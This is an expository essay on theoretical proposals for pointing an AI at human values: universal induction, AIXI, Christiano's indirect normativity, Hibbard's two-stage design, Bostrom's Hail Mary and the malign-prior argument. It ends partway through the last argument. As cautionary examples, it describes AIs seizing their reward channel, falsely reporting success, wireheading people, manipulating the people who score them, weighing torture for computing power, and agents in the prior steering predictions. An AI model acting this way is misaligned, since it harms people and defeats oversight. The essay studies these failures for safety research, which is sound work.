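# Locating human values through universal induction or through an AI's model of its own origins

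## What it means to locate human values in the world

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. The usual methods either write a goal into the system or train it on human feedback. In a small family of theoretical proposals, designers would instead give the AI a mathematical definition that picks out certain people, or the agents that built the AI, inside the AI's own model of the world. The AI would then pursue whatever those agents want. Many of these proposals assume a machine with unlimited computing power. The main question is whether the definition would still mean the right thing if a very capable system followed it exactly.

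An AI that predicts the world accurately has to model people, because people cause much of what it observes, and a good enough model of a person includes what the person wants. Having this information does not make the AI act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this to contraception. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. An AI could likewise understand what its makers want and pursue something else.

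Soares also sketches how a designer could supply the missing connection. The designer would identify one part of the AI's model as the "model of the operator", write explicit rules that extract preferences from that part, and use those preferences to set the AI's ratings of outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the right part, because the parts of a world model are not labeled.

### The pointer problem

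A world hypothesis is a program or other mathematical object that describes a whole candidate universe. It might consist of the positions of particles and their laws of motion, with no entry for "human". A pointer is a rule that picks out one thing, such as a person, inside a world hypothesis. The pointer problem is to find a rule that picks out the right thing and keeps doing so when the AI revises its beliefs about what the world contains.

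Soares illustrates the last requirement with a system whose only goal is to make diamond. The programmers work with atomic physics, so they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the system's model and counts those bonded to four others. When the system later adopts nuclear physics, its model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no atoms as basic objects, and the tool finds no carbon. The system then rates all outcomes under its best hypothesis equally, so its actions depend on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. A rule that finds "the operator" could fail in the same way if the system's model of the operator changes from a simple decision-maker to a mass of cells and then to quantum fields.

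John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty that remains after an AI has located a person in its model of the world. Wentworth treats the human as an ideal reasoner with a utility function, which represents what the human wants by giving each outcome a number. The inputs to that function are things the human infers, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These are variables in the human's model, and an AI with a better model may have no matching variables. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost. If the AI adopts the human's model, it predicts badly, and if it keeps its own, part of what the human cares about is undefined. Wentworth does not think every concept is as hard to match as "ghost". Even an alien with a very different model could notice the repeating pattern that people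 call a tree, because studying one tree helps to predict the next. A complete solution would therefore have to get from the AI's model to the person, and then from the person's concepts back to things in the AI's model.

### Why a reward signal or a camera image is a poor rule

The simplest pointer to human values is the reward channel used in reinforcement learning. The designer sends the system a number, the reward, through this channel, and the system learns to make that number large. This in effect defines what people want as whatever arrives on the channel. Soares objects that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control over the channel. It could then set the reward itself, and under this definition that would not be a mistake.

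Images have a related weakness. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds has a genocide in a country that gets little attention. Most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. The person ranks the world low when the pictures do show mass graves, usually in news broadcasts. The AI may well conclude that people want their genocides kept out of the news. Soares describes a smaller case with the same structure, in which an operator asks the system to hide a friend who is in danger. The system can either take the friend to safety or abandon the friend, report success, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Abandoning the friend rates higher if the outcome is judged by what the operator observes.

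If the AI is supposed to learn what lies behind the signal, its data may not settle which cause it learns. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, illustrates the problem with a person whose muscles are connected to sensors that feed the AI. The AI could learn a pointer to the muscles or a pointer to the sensors, and both fit the same data. The two differ in what they predict only when someone, perhaps the AI, interferes with the sensors, so more ordinary data does not help. A preference for simple explanations does not obviously help either, since the sensors are the nearer cause of the signal and the muscles are a step further back.

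Patching the rule case by case does not look promising. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have another system produce as many as possible. The easiest way to score well is to mass-produce small animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. If the designer then insists on real humans, the system can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate their brains directly. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.) Each patch blocks one strategy, and the system then looks for another. The proposals that define a person inside the world model try to avoid this by making the definition refer only to the person and not to anything downstream of the person.

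### Programs as hypotheses

To state such a definition precisely, a designer must specify "all the ways the world might be". Universal induction does this by treating every program as a hypothesis and preferring short programs. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff first published the basics of the idea in a November 1960 report to address problems in applying Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

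The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of one thousand nines has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself, so a program that prints it has to contain the digits. Likewise, the complexity of a hypothesis h is the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions.

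The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives each computable hypothesis h the starting weight 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h. Each extra bit halves the weight, and no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below one. Running a program made of fair coin flips on the universal machine U gives nearly the same prior. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), and the probability that the output begins with x agrees, up to a constant factor, with the universal prior's prediction for x. Simple outputs are likely because short programs are likely to come up by chance.

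When data D arrives, each weight changes by Bayes's rule:

new weight of h = 2^(−K(h)) × P(D | h) ÷ (the same product summed over all hypotheses)

Here P(D | h) is the probability that h gives to the data. If two hypotheses, programs of 100 and 110 bits, fit the data equally well, P(D | h) is the same for both, and the shorter one keeps 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the longer. If the 110-bit program then predicts each new bit with certainty and is always right, while the 100-bit program treats each bit as a coin flip, every observation halves the shorter program's relative weight. After ten bits the two have equal weight, and after twenty the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter.

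Universal induction rests on a strong theorem about prediction. If some computable process μ generates the data, then the expected total gap between the inductor's predictions and those of μ, summed over all time in one standard measure, is at most about K(μ) × ln 2. For a process whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693 however long the sequence runs, so the expected error per prediction must approach zero. The theorem covers only predictions, so it does not guarantee that the programs with the most weight represent "the user" as a distinct object, or that the people in them are easy to find.

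Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) note in *Algorithmic probability* that the prior is not computable. One reason is that no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the required output. A real system can therefore only approximate the prior, but a definition that uses it can still be exact, just as an infinite sum can be defined exactly before anyone has added it up.

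The other limit is the choice of U. If an interpreter of c bits lets computer B run programs written for computer A, then the complexity of any string measured on B exceeds its complexity measured on A by at most c. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff proved in his first long paper on the subject. It makes K a reasonable measure for long strings, but it doesn't settle close comparisons. Suppose the interpreters between A and B are 20 bits long in each direction. A hypothesis of 100 bits on A then has between 80 and 120 bits on B, and one of 110 bits has between 90 and 130, so their order can reverse. For any string, someone could design a computer on which a one-bit program prints it. Researchers exclude such machines by asking for a "natural" computer, but nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. When two hypotheses disagree about future observations, enough data outweighs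 any constant. But a pointer to the muscles and a pointer to the sensors may agree on everything the AI sees before it acts, in which case the constant could determine which one it favors.

### AIXI and its two gaps

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal agent built on this prior. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return its percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. At every step, AIXI calculates the expected total reward of each available course of action up to some horizon, weighting all hypotheses by their simplicity and their fit with its history so far. It then takes the best next action. Nobody could run AIXI, because its prior is uncomputable. Researchers use it as a reference point for what an unlimited agent would do, and Kosoy takes it as the starting point of the learning-theoretic programme. Two of the problems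 Kosoy lists are gaps that bear directly on locating human values.

AIXI, as defined, has goals only about its own observations, whereas a person can care how many people have malaria without ever seeing the figure. To fix this, one could translate a goal about the world into one about observations, by giving each stream of observations the average value of the worlds that could have produced it. Kosoy objects that this averages over possible universes, whereas one wants guarantees about the actual universe. A more basic objection is that different agents have different observations and no natural prior covers all of them jointly, so one cannot even say in this framework that an AI and a human have "aligned" preferences. This is a serious defect for a project that aims to have an AI adopt someone else's goals.

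AIXI's hypotheses are also written from its own viewpoint. When physicists call a theory simple, they mean that its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI measures the simplicity of a rule that maps its actions to its percepts, which Kosoy compares to doing physics with equations for the coloured points on one person's retina. This assumes that the agent stands outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is computing the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains another AIXI. Kosoy also connects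 the privileged viewpoint with malign hypotheses, which predict well so far but contain agents who shape the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. An AI that is supposed to find out who made it also needs to appear in its own model as a thing with causes, but nothing in AIXI's formalism marks any object inside a hypothesis as AIXI itself.

One way to try to close this second gap is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as parts of one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, and their results are mixed. In a trivially simple environment that returns each action to the agent as its next percept, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole run of percepts falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. If the predictor instead rescales its probabilities so that they sum to one at each step, it learns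 every deterministic environment in the class. The failure is a worst case that needs an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one. They consider reflective AIXI, a version whose hypotheses can include agents like itself, more promising, though it also assumes unlimited computation. Joint AIXI's reward is still part of its percept, so this variant does not close the gap about goals.

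### Two routes and their common steps

The proposals respond to these gaps in two ways. Some keep universal induction and search all programs, weighted by simplicity, for something the designer can describe. This may be a person whose recorded behaviour the program must reproduce, a particular file, or an optimiser, meaning any process that pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, as evolution and people do. Others have the AI work out which agents caused it to exist and infer their goals, so it uses its own origins instead of a record or a file to locate human values. Kosoy's protocol, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls Physicalist Superimitation, takes the second approach.

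Both routes pass through much the same steps, though not always in the same order:

1. Model the world. The AI holds many world hypotheses and weighs them by simplicity and by fit with its observations. Kosoy's version also needs the bridge transform, an operation that turns a world hypothesis into a statement of which programs are running.
2. Pick out a candidate in each hypothesis. A world contains many agents, among them animals, other AIs, people long dead and perhaps the AI's own descendants. The definition has to single out the user, the agent whose goals the AI should serve.
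3. Infer what the candidate wants. Any behaviour at all fits a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the inference has to penalise contrived answers.
4. Reject impostors. A sensor or a crude simulation may pass for the person. Kosoy's protocol discards every hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one, and does so before it infers any goals.
5. Act. The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, and in each hypothesis it counts the utility of the user it found there.

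The last step requires choosing how to combine the hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis has weight 0.8 and another 0.2. The user in the first rates plan A at 0.9 and plan B at 0.6, and the user in the second rates A at 0 and B at 0.6. A weighted average gives plan A 0.72 and plan B 0.60, so the AI picks A, even though it is the worst result for the second user. These averages are meaningful only if both users' utilities are on the same scale, and utility functions do not come with a common scale. Kosoy says simple averaging is probably not the best way to combine the hypotheses, and suggests a further stage in which the possible users bargain, with the averaged policy as the fallback if they fail to agree.

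## Defining human values through the shortest program that fits a record

The most direct way to define human values with universal induction is to record a person and search for the shortest program that reproduces the record. If the program also responds to new situations as the person would, it can stand in for the person, and a designer can define the AI's goal as whatever the stand-in would eventually decide. The researcher Paul Christiano gave a precise definition along these lines in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the general strategy, in which the designer refers to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions instead of writing the values down (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

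### From a record to a number

Christiano's definition combines a model of a person, H, with a computer, T. To obtain H, researchers would scan one person's brain or record the person's replies to many inputs, and H would be the simplest model that explains the data. If the record consists of inputs x₁ to xₙ and replies y₁ to yₙ, then

H = the shortest program p for which p(x₁) = y₁, …, p(xₙ) = yₙ

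Real data contain noise, so a workable version would choose the program with the most weight after updating the universal prior on the record.

T is an ideal computer with no limit on speed or memory. Christiano announced the proposal in an April 2012 forum post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and one suggestion in the discussion under it is to specify T as the programming language Python with unlimited memory. In effect, the definition gives the modelled person a terminal connected to T. The person can run any program, build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, and take as long as necessary to work out what the AI should do. The process ends with a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

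A mathematical definition already fixes the number that the AI is asked to raise, but Christiano argues that the process inside the definition can simulate the AI. The modelled people can use T to study a world like ours, watch what the AI does there, and choose the number accordingly. The AI then has a reason to behave well if it regards its decision as settling what every exact simulation of it does, and the participants assume a decision theory with this property. The modelled people could even make a high number conditional on the AI replacing itself with a different sort of agent that they have designed. One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade, since the AI has power over our world but cares only about the number, while the modelled people set the number but care about our world.

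This arrangement also gives the AI a reason to influence the people who set the number. Another commenter therefore proposed that the initial program take no input and deliver its result blindly, so that the AI cannot influence it. But people who score the AI's conduct have to look at it eventually, and the discussion leaves them to work out how to examine a very capable system without being manipulated.

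Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But he claims that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without caveats would not obviously cause terrible consequences. In the announcement he writes that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets critics state their objections concretely. Researchers still want a target of this kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists a mathematically well-defined function to align to, "even a slow and impractical one", among the things its current research programme needs.

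### Acting on a definition that nobody can compute

No physical computer could run H and T to the end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, explains the appeal of such a definition by comparing U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody can count them, but the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime, which gives a good estimate of the total.

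An AI could hold beliefs about U in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can get more computing power by buying it or by torturing an engineer for a password. From what it knows about people, it thinks the torture plan has a 99% chance of leading to a U of 0 and a 1% chance of leading to a U of 1, for an expected value of 0.01. It expects buying to lead to a U of 0.6, so it buys the computing power without having run any part of the definition.

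The example assumes that the AI can connect what it knows about people with the formula for U. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this assumption with a thought experiment about a cryptographic hash, a short string that is easy to compute from data but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the designer gives the AI only the hash of the brain scans, and the definition of H begins with a brute-force search for the scans that produce it. U is the same number as before, and people still expect it to count against torture because they know whose brain was scanned. The AI cannot infer this from the formula unless it reverses the hash. We therefore cannot assume that an AI can reason about U in every way that people can.

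Defenders replied that the AI could notice that humans predict one another well, and then borrow their models or ask them. The critic answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything, and that nobody knows how to formally pose a question about "torture". The first objection looks weaker now than in 2012, since language models trained on human text readily predict that people disapprove of torture. But the critic is still right on the main point, that the AI has to learn from the world, and not from the formula, that the formula refers to a person.

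An AI that can estimate U roughly may seek a better estimate. One participant warned that it might "eat the universe" to get the computing power. Another pointed out that the AI starts with no understanding of human values, so it has no moral guidance while it gathers resources. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* raises much the same concern about designs of this type, which seem to require superhuman optimising power before the AI can solve its philosophical problems. The reply in the 2012 discussion was that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. That is plausible if the AI can reach the easy verdicts about U early and with little computation, but the hash example casts doubt on this.

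### Why the shortest program may not be a person

All of this assumes that H is a model of a person. Christiano gave a reason to doubt this in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), four months before he published the proposal. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mostly of that description, so the search will have found the laws of physics and nothing about the human alone.

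To see how this could happen, suppose that researchers record ten million bits of one person's replies. All the lengths below are invented.

| Program that reproduces the record | Length in bits | Its reply to a new input |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the record | 10,000,000 | None |
| A model of the person's brain | 1,000,000 | What the modelled brain would do |
| The laws of physics and the starting state (3,000), plus an address that says where and when to read off the replies (2,000) | 5,000 | Undefined |

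The brain model is long because it has to contain the person's memories and habits. The physics program can omit them because it computes the history of the universe, in which the person grows up and acquires them, and the address then specifies where to look in that history. Under the universal prior, the physics program gets 2^995,000 times the weight of the brain model. A different choice of universal computer might shift the lengths by some thousands of bits, which would be too little to change this result.

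The program's output on new inputs matters more than its length, because the definition uses H to answer questions that nobody ever put to the real person, beginning with whatever appears on the terminal. A brain model can take new inputs, since one can change the signals on the optic nerve and compute what follows. The physics program computes a single history, in which the person received only the recorded inputs. Given a new input, the program might ignore it and return what the person actually said at that moment, or it might alter the simulated world by some rule that plays no part in reproducing the record. These versions all fit the record perfectly, and there is little reason to expect the shortest to be the one the designer had in mind. The designer could add a rule that shows the new input to the person inside the simulation, but writing that rule would require first finding the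 person there, which is the pointer problem again.

Brain scans do not obviously help, because a program that specifies the laws of physics and the scanner's location will also reproduce the scanner's output. Kosoy's example has a similar ambiguity between muscles and sensors.

One natural remedy is to penalise running time, because simulating a universe to obtain one person's replies takes an enormous amount of computation. But if each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, a simulation of 2^500 steps adds only 500 bits, and the physics program still wins easily in the example. A strict time limit would exclude it, but might also exclude accurate brain models in favour of crude ones. Random physics could also weaken the hazard, because the program would have to specify which of many possible histories occurred, and picking out the history that contains this particular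 person might take about as many bits as describing the person.

Christiano lists other hazards. The recorded agent may realise that others are trying to model it and shape its behaviour accordingly, and agents elsewhere who simulate the recorded person may be able to control what the simulated person says. He thought that a different measure of complexity, or a more specific model of computation, might deal with one hazard or another, but he saw no ready general solution. A defender was more optimistic in the comments on *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 reply to Christiano's proposal. The defender describes a version in which the AI looks for the most likely program behind a long string of bits that a human has produced, asks how to separate the human from the rest of the world, and expects clever tricks to solve this problem but does not name any.

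### Handing the problem to a simulated person

Even if the search returns a working model of a person, the modelled person still has to decide what the AI should value, and much of the 2012 discussion was about whether handing the question over to the model helps. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that it does not. According to the essay, the proposal assumes one very powerful function that produces a causal model of a researcher and another that asks the model to solve the problem, and all the difficulty lies in these two functions. The essay recommends instead finding out how humans actually make choices, idealising that procedure by its own criteria, and building the result into an AI. Making an AI friendly to the worm *C. elegans* would start with working out the worm's decision procedure, and the essay treats the human case as fundamentally the same. A commenter with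 a similar view compared the proposal, in response to Christiano's announcement, to building a city on the moon to solve global warming.

Christiano argues for delegating because people who live under the threat of catastrophe can then spend their effort on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". A defender added that researchers had a workable approach to the delegated problem but none to the direct one. Delegation also lets the designer avoid choosing a moral theory. A participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* liked the 2012 design because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. These are real advantages, but they depend on the modelled person being able to do the philosophy, and the critics are right that the definition does not explain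 how to do it.

The person would have to be fairly capable. One commenter observed that a village fool would fail and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent human would not, but nobody offered a way to test this. The early stages may be the hardest, because the person begins alone. Another commenter said the person would have to create emulations of other people, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including the person's own, and called this "far too hard for one person".

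Participants also raised more ordinary failures. Someone locked in a box for a lifetime to answer a moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making the surroundings extremely pleasant and finding company. Critics then worried that a person with complete control over the environment might put off the task forever, or start with an attractive companion and end up stimulating their own reward centres. The person might also start an endless computation by accident. Christiano would let T interrupt programs that run longer than, say, a million years, but he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long computations eventually, which any fixed limit would prevent.

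An able person with an unlimited computer would presumably want a better thinker than any human, and might well build an AI inside the definition. This would raise the alignment problem again, because if the inner AI has the wrong goals and gains control of the output, the real AI will pursue whatever number it produces. One commenter thought it reasonable to assume that people with infinite resources would solve this problem before they built a dangerous system by accident, but thought the assumption needed proof. Having no competitors and no deadline would help the modelled people, but nobody outside could see a mistake and restart the process. The modelled people would also have moral limits. A decent person might refuse to look for colleagues by simulating whole histories of Earth, since the simulations would contain a great deal of suffering.

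Christiano later favoured a process that depends less on one person thinking alone for centuries. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes it as a human who can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as the same human would with access to the same kind of machine. Christiano called this the best precisely specified model he then had of "a human's enlightened judgment". The people in it can pass parts of a question to one another, but the definition still needs an exact imitation of a human.

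Another forum post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, reports a further objection and says that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post deliberately leaves the objection unstated, which makes it hard to judge. It indicates only that the argument combines the proposal with "basilisks", scenarios in which a hypothetical agent blackmails those who reason about it. A commenter replied that the modelled researchers could notice any such problem that people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready.

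### Hibbard's search for a model of the whole environment

Bill Hibbard, who made the 2001 proposal about happy faces, published a different design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* in 2012. The design searches for the most probable program for the whole environment, rather than one that reproduces a single person, and then consults the people in that environment. If the program turns out to be the laws of physics, that does no harm, because the design calls for a model of the world.

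Hibbard also replaces the uncomputable search with a finite one. His hypotheses are programs with a fixed amount of memory and a source of random numbers. He gives a program q of length |q| the prior weight 4^(−|q|). He uses 4 because one of his programs may be the beginning of another, and weights based on 2 would then add up to more than one. Given a history h of actions and observations, the AI adopts the single program with the largest value of

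P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

To show that the search ends, Hibbard considers a program that lists the observations. It fits the history with probability 1, so if it is n bits long, it scores 4^(−n). A longer program scores less even if it fits perfectly, so the AI only has to check programs of up to n bits. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the search is feasible. If the list takes 1,000 bits, there are about 2 × 10^301 programs to check. The argument also does not show that the highest-scoring program is true. With a short history, that program may be the list itself, which does not model any people. And because the AI keeps only one program, it ignores any that score almost as well but model different people.

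A first-stage system carries out this search by observing many separate AIs of about human level as they converse with every human. It never acts on the world, and its only output is the finished model. Hibbard proves that it has no incentive to do anything other than produce the model, since its criterion depends only on a completed history. The proof does not cover the conversational AIs, which he assumes are safe.

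Hibbard reads values from the model by having a second-stage system question the modelled people, rather than by analysing the program's internal states for preferences. The system asks them, in ordinary language and through the same channel that the conversational AIs used, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. Because the model is random, the system averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. It can collect ratings of a huge number of situations that nobody would think to mention in a written list of values. The channel also lets the system talk to a modelled person without first finding the person's brain in the program. This solves only part of the pointer problem, because Hibbard's formulas refer to the history of each person "as modeled" in the program, and he gives no rule for telling which part of the program's state belongs to whom.

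A system that maximised these ratings would have a reason to change people so that they gave higher ones. Hibbard therefore has people as they are when the second stage begins judge the future. The system runs two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the future moment in question, and connects them so that the present person can explore the future by sight and sound for a short time before giving a rating. The utility of a future is then

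u = the average, over all the people on a list, of f(the present person's rating of that future)

The designers make the list, which contains the humans alive at the start, so the system gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings, which favours the worst off. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.087, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still judges one time from the viewpoint of people at another. He concedes that the design is "collectivist and intrusive", contrary to his own somewhat libertarian instincts.

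Hibbard offers no proof that the second-stage system avoids all unintended behaviour. He notes that the modelled person only visualises the future and does not live in it, and that human values do not satisfy the conditions for a utility function. He also assumes that different people's ratings are comparable because they all range from 0 to 1. He argues that the system will not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to zero. This seems right for outcomes that a visitor can recognise, but it is less convincing for harms that a short visit would miss. Wentworth's example of the pictures that leave out a genocide applies here almost unchanged. Christiano's modelled person has unlimited time to look for hidden harms but may become a very different person while looking, whereas Hibbard's stays close to the person the system observed but has to judge quickly.

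### Data, new inputs and reflection

More data does not always bring these definitions closer to a person. With the invented lengths used earlier, the shortest program for a 3,000-bit record is the one that copies it. Beyond roughly 5,000 bits, the physics program is the shortest, and the brain model never is. Christiano's definition therefore needs some restriction on the candidate programs as well as a long record. Hibbard's needs enough data for the most probable program to contain the actual people, not just rough summaries of what they tend to say.

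Both designs then use the model far outside the record. The error bound for universal induction applies only to the process that produced the data, so it does not cover someone spending centuries with an unlimited computer, which no real person has ever done. Small errors could also accumulate. If the model had a one in 10,000 chance each simulated day of making a choice the real person would not have made, it would make about 18 such choices in 500 years. Some might be trivial, but an early one could change the surroundings for all later choices.

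*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that choices about the model are moral choices. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, is part of what grounds human empathy. The essay argues that choosing how long to run the simulation is also a moral choice, and one on which nobody has reliable intuitions. It grants that the modelled person's moral views might eventually settle, so that the exact length would not matter. But they might settle on a mistaken view that resists further argument, and an AI that optimises hard for a slightly wrong utility function can produce a world very unlike the one people wanted.

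Reflection could also go wrong without any mistake in the reasoning. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* suggested that if our actual values have a large selfish component, the modelled people would eventually realise this and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans who wrote the definition.

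## Optimisers inside the universal prior, as a source of values and as a threat

A program of a few thousand bits could describe a whole universe, and intelligent agents may arise in that universe without being written into the program. The universal prior gives some weight to every such program, so it contains many agents with their own goals. A designer could try to use these agents as a source of values, but the agents could also try to influence anyone who makes decisions with the prior. Both possibilities matter for locating human values because a rule that searches all programs for people will also search the programs that contain these agents.

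### Asking superintelligences elsewhere what to do

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposes a fallback for designers who cannot specify human values in time. A goal that is easy to program, such as calculating digits of π, would not make an AI safe, and nobody knows how to program one that might turn out well, such as doing what humanity would want on fuller reflection. In the "Hail Mary" approach, the AI instead follows the lead of superintelligent systems that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Some of them may have values fairly close to ours, and following those would be better than filling the universe with paperclips.

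In the earliest version, the AI copies whatever physical structures it believes alien superintelligences build. It will not know these structures exactly, so it needs a measure of how close a copy is. People regard a large human and a small human as similar, but by a crude physical measure the large human may be closer to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to the small human.

Another version has the AI ask a hypothetical question instead of copying. The AI looks for alien superintelligences in its world model and predicts how they would reply to a message that describes its situation and asks for a program to run. It never sends the message, but acts on the predicted reply. An alien system might supply a program that carries out the considered wishes of whatever civilisation runs it, or one that serves the alien system itself. This approach avoids writing down human values but still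 runs into the pointer problem, because designers would need a way to find and question agents in a world model that does not exist yet, and a definition of the counterfactual.

The new idea in Bostrom's paper is a trade. Designers would make the AI want other superintelligences to produce a "cookie", a small object that costs them almost nothing, such as a particular one-megabyte file. In return, the alien systems would get some influence over what the AI does here. The two sides never communicate. Each predicts the other and acts on the prediction, which philosophers call acausal trade. Let U₁ be the AI's main goal and U₂ the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie. When U₁ is positive, the AI maximises (leaving out a negligible extra term)

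U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where γ sets the importance of the cookies. Suppose the attempt to load human values has failed, so that U₁ counts paperclips, and the AI controls 10^11 galaxies. With γ = 0.1, persuading another 1% of the alien systems to make a cookie multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI would give up about 10^8 galaxies for it. (Bostrom says 10^9, which is ten times what his formula gives.) If the aliens capture 1% of that, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the say among them, people still get 100 galaxies. Bostrom concludes that a little motivation would go a long way, since some human values need only limited resources.

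The trade also creates bad incentives. If influence depends on the fraction of superintelligences that make cookies, an alien system gains by spawning copies of itself, and the competition could use up everything on offer. Bostrom suggests counting only superintelligences that no earlier superintelligence brought about. Each system would then have a motive to prevent others from arising, although distance would usually stop it. He also considers filtering by origin to find friendlier systems. For example, if designers thought AIs descended from brain emulations were kinder than AIs produced by genetic algorithms, they could listen only to the former. He expects such a filter to be easier to program than "an AI with human-friendly values".

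### The average over all optimisers

A simpler design would tell the AI to find every optimiser in its hypotheses and serve them all in proportion to their weight. The AI's goal would then be

V(outcome) = the sum of w(h) × 2^(−b) × u(outcome)

over every hypothesis h and every optimiser in it. Here w(h) is the weight of the hypothesis, b is the number of bits it takes to pick out the optimiser, and u is the optimiser's utility function. Even if all the utilities were on a common scale, humans would have almost no influence on the result.

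Suppose a description of our universe takes 500 bits and picking out humanity takes another 150. Humanity's weight is then 2^(−650). A hill-climbing program, which repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the result improves, might take only 100 bits, which would give it 2^550 times humanity's weight. The search would mostly return the goals of very simple optimisers. Requiring intelligence would exclude these but still admit every civilisation in every simple universe. If a billion universes have descriptions as short as ours and each contains a thousand civilisations equally easy to pick out, humanity's share is one in 10^12. The AI's observations can rule out universes that look different from ours, but that still leaves the other optimisers in our own, including evolution, animals and other AIs.

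Bostrom suggests that, instead of averaging, the AIs that different aliens specify could negotiate a joint program while sealed off from the outside world. This might protect a small group better than averaging would, but humans would still be a small group.

The share changes completely if the definition also requires a connection with the AI. Let s be the AI's source code, and count an optimiser only if it built a machine that runs s. If s is a million bits long, a civilisation that picks a million-bit program at random has a 2^(−1,000,000) chance of producing it. Almost every optimiser left in the sum therefore has some reason to produce s, and the obvious candidates are the people who wrote it. The search for optimisers becomes a search for the AI's makers, and the designer doesn't have to describe a human. Kosoy describes a related use of source code in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with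 Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan. An agent searches a hypothetical universe for the places where its own code runs, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there.

"Built" is still too vague, since the programmers, their employer, the chip factory and biological evolution all helped to produce the machine. More seriously, a civilisation that simulates our history also builds a machine that runs s. Bostrom explains a similar failure with a cookie that contains the human genome. The hope was that only AIs whose makers resembled us would know what to produce. In a sparsely populated universe, nobody else has our DNA. In a universe crowded enough to contain another species with our DNA, there are so many species that almost any plausible genome is some AI's cookie. An advanced system could then produce any plausible genome and still be likely to reach someone. A long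 and unusual key prevents accidental matches, but it does not stop agents from matching it on purpose.

### Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 Christiano argued that agents inside the universal prior would have a motive to match other people's observations and might come to dominate the prior's predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, filled in the steps of the argument and added examples. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts, and LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of them from 2018 to 2025.

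1. A short program describes a universe in which life evolves and a civilisation lasts for a very long time.
2. The civilisation discovers that its physics is extremely simple in some model of computation. It infers that people in other universes may use that model to define a universal prior and make decisions with it. It cares, at least a little, about what happens in those universes.
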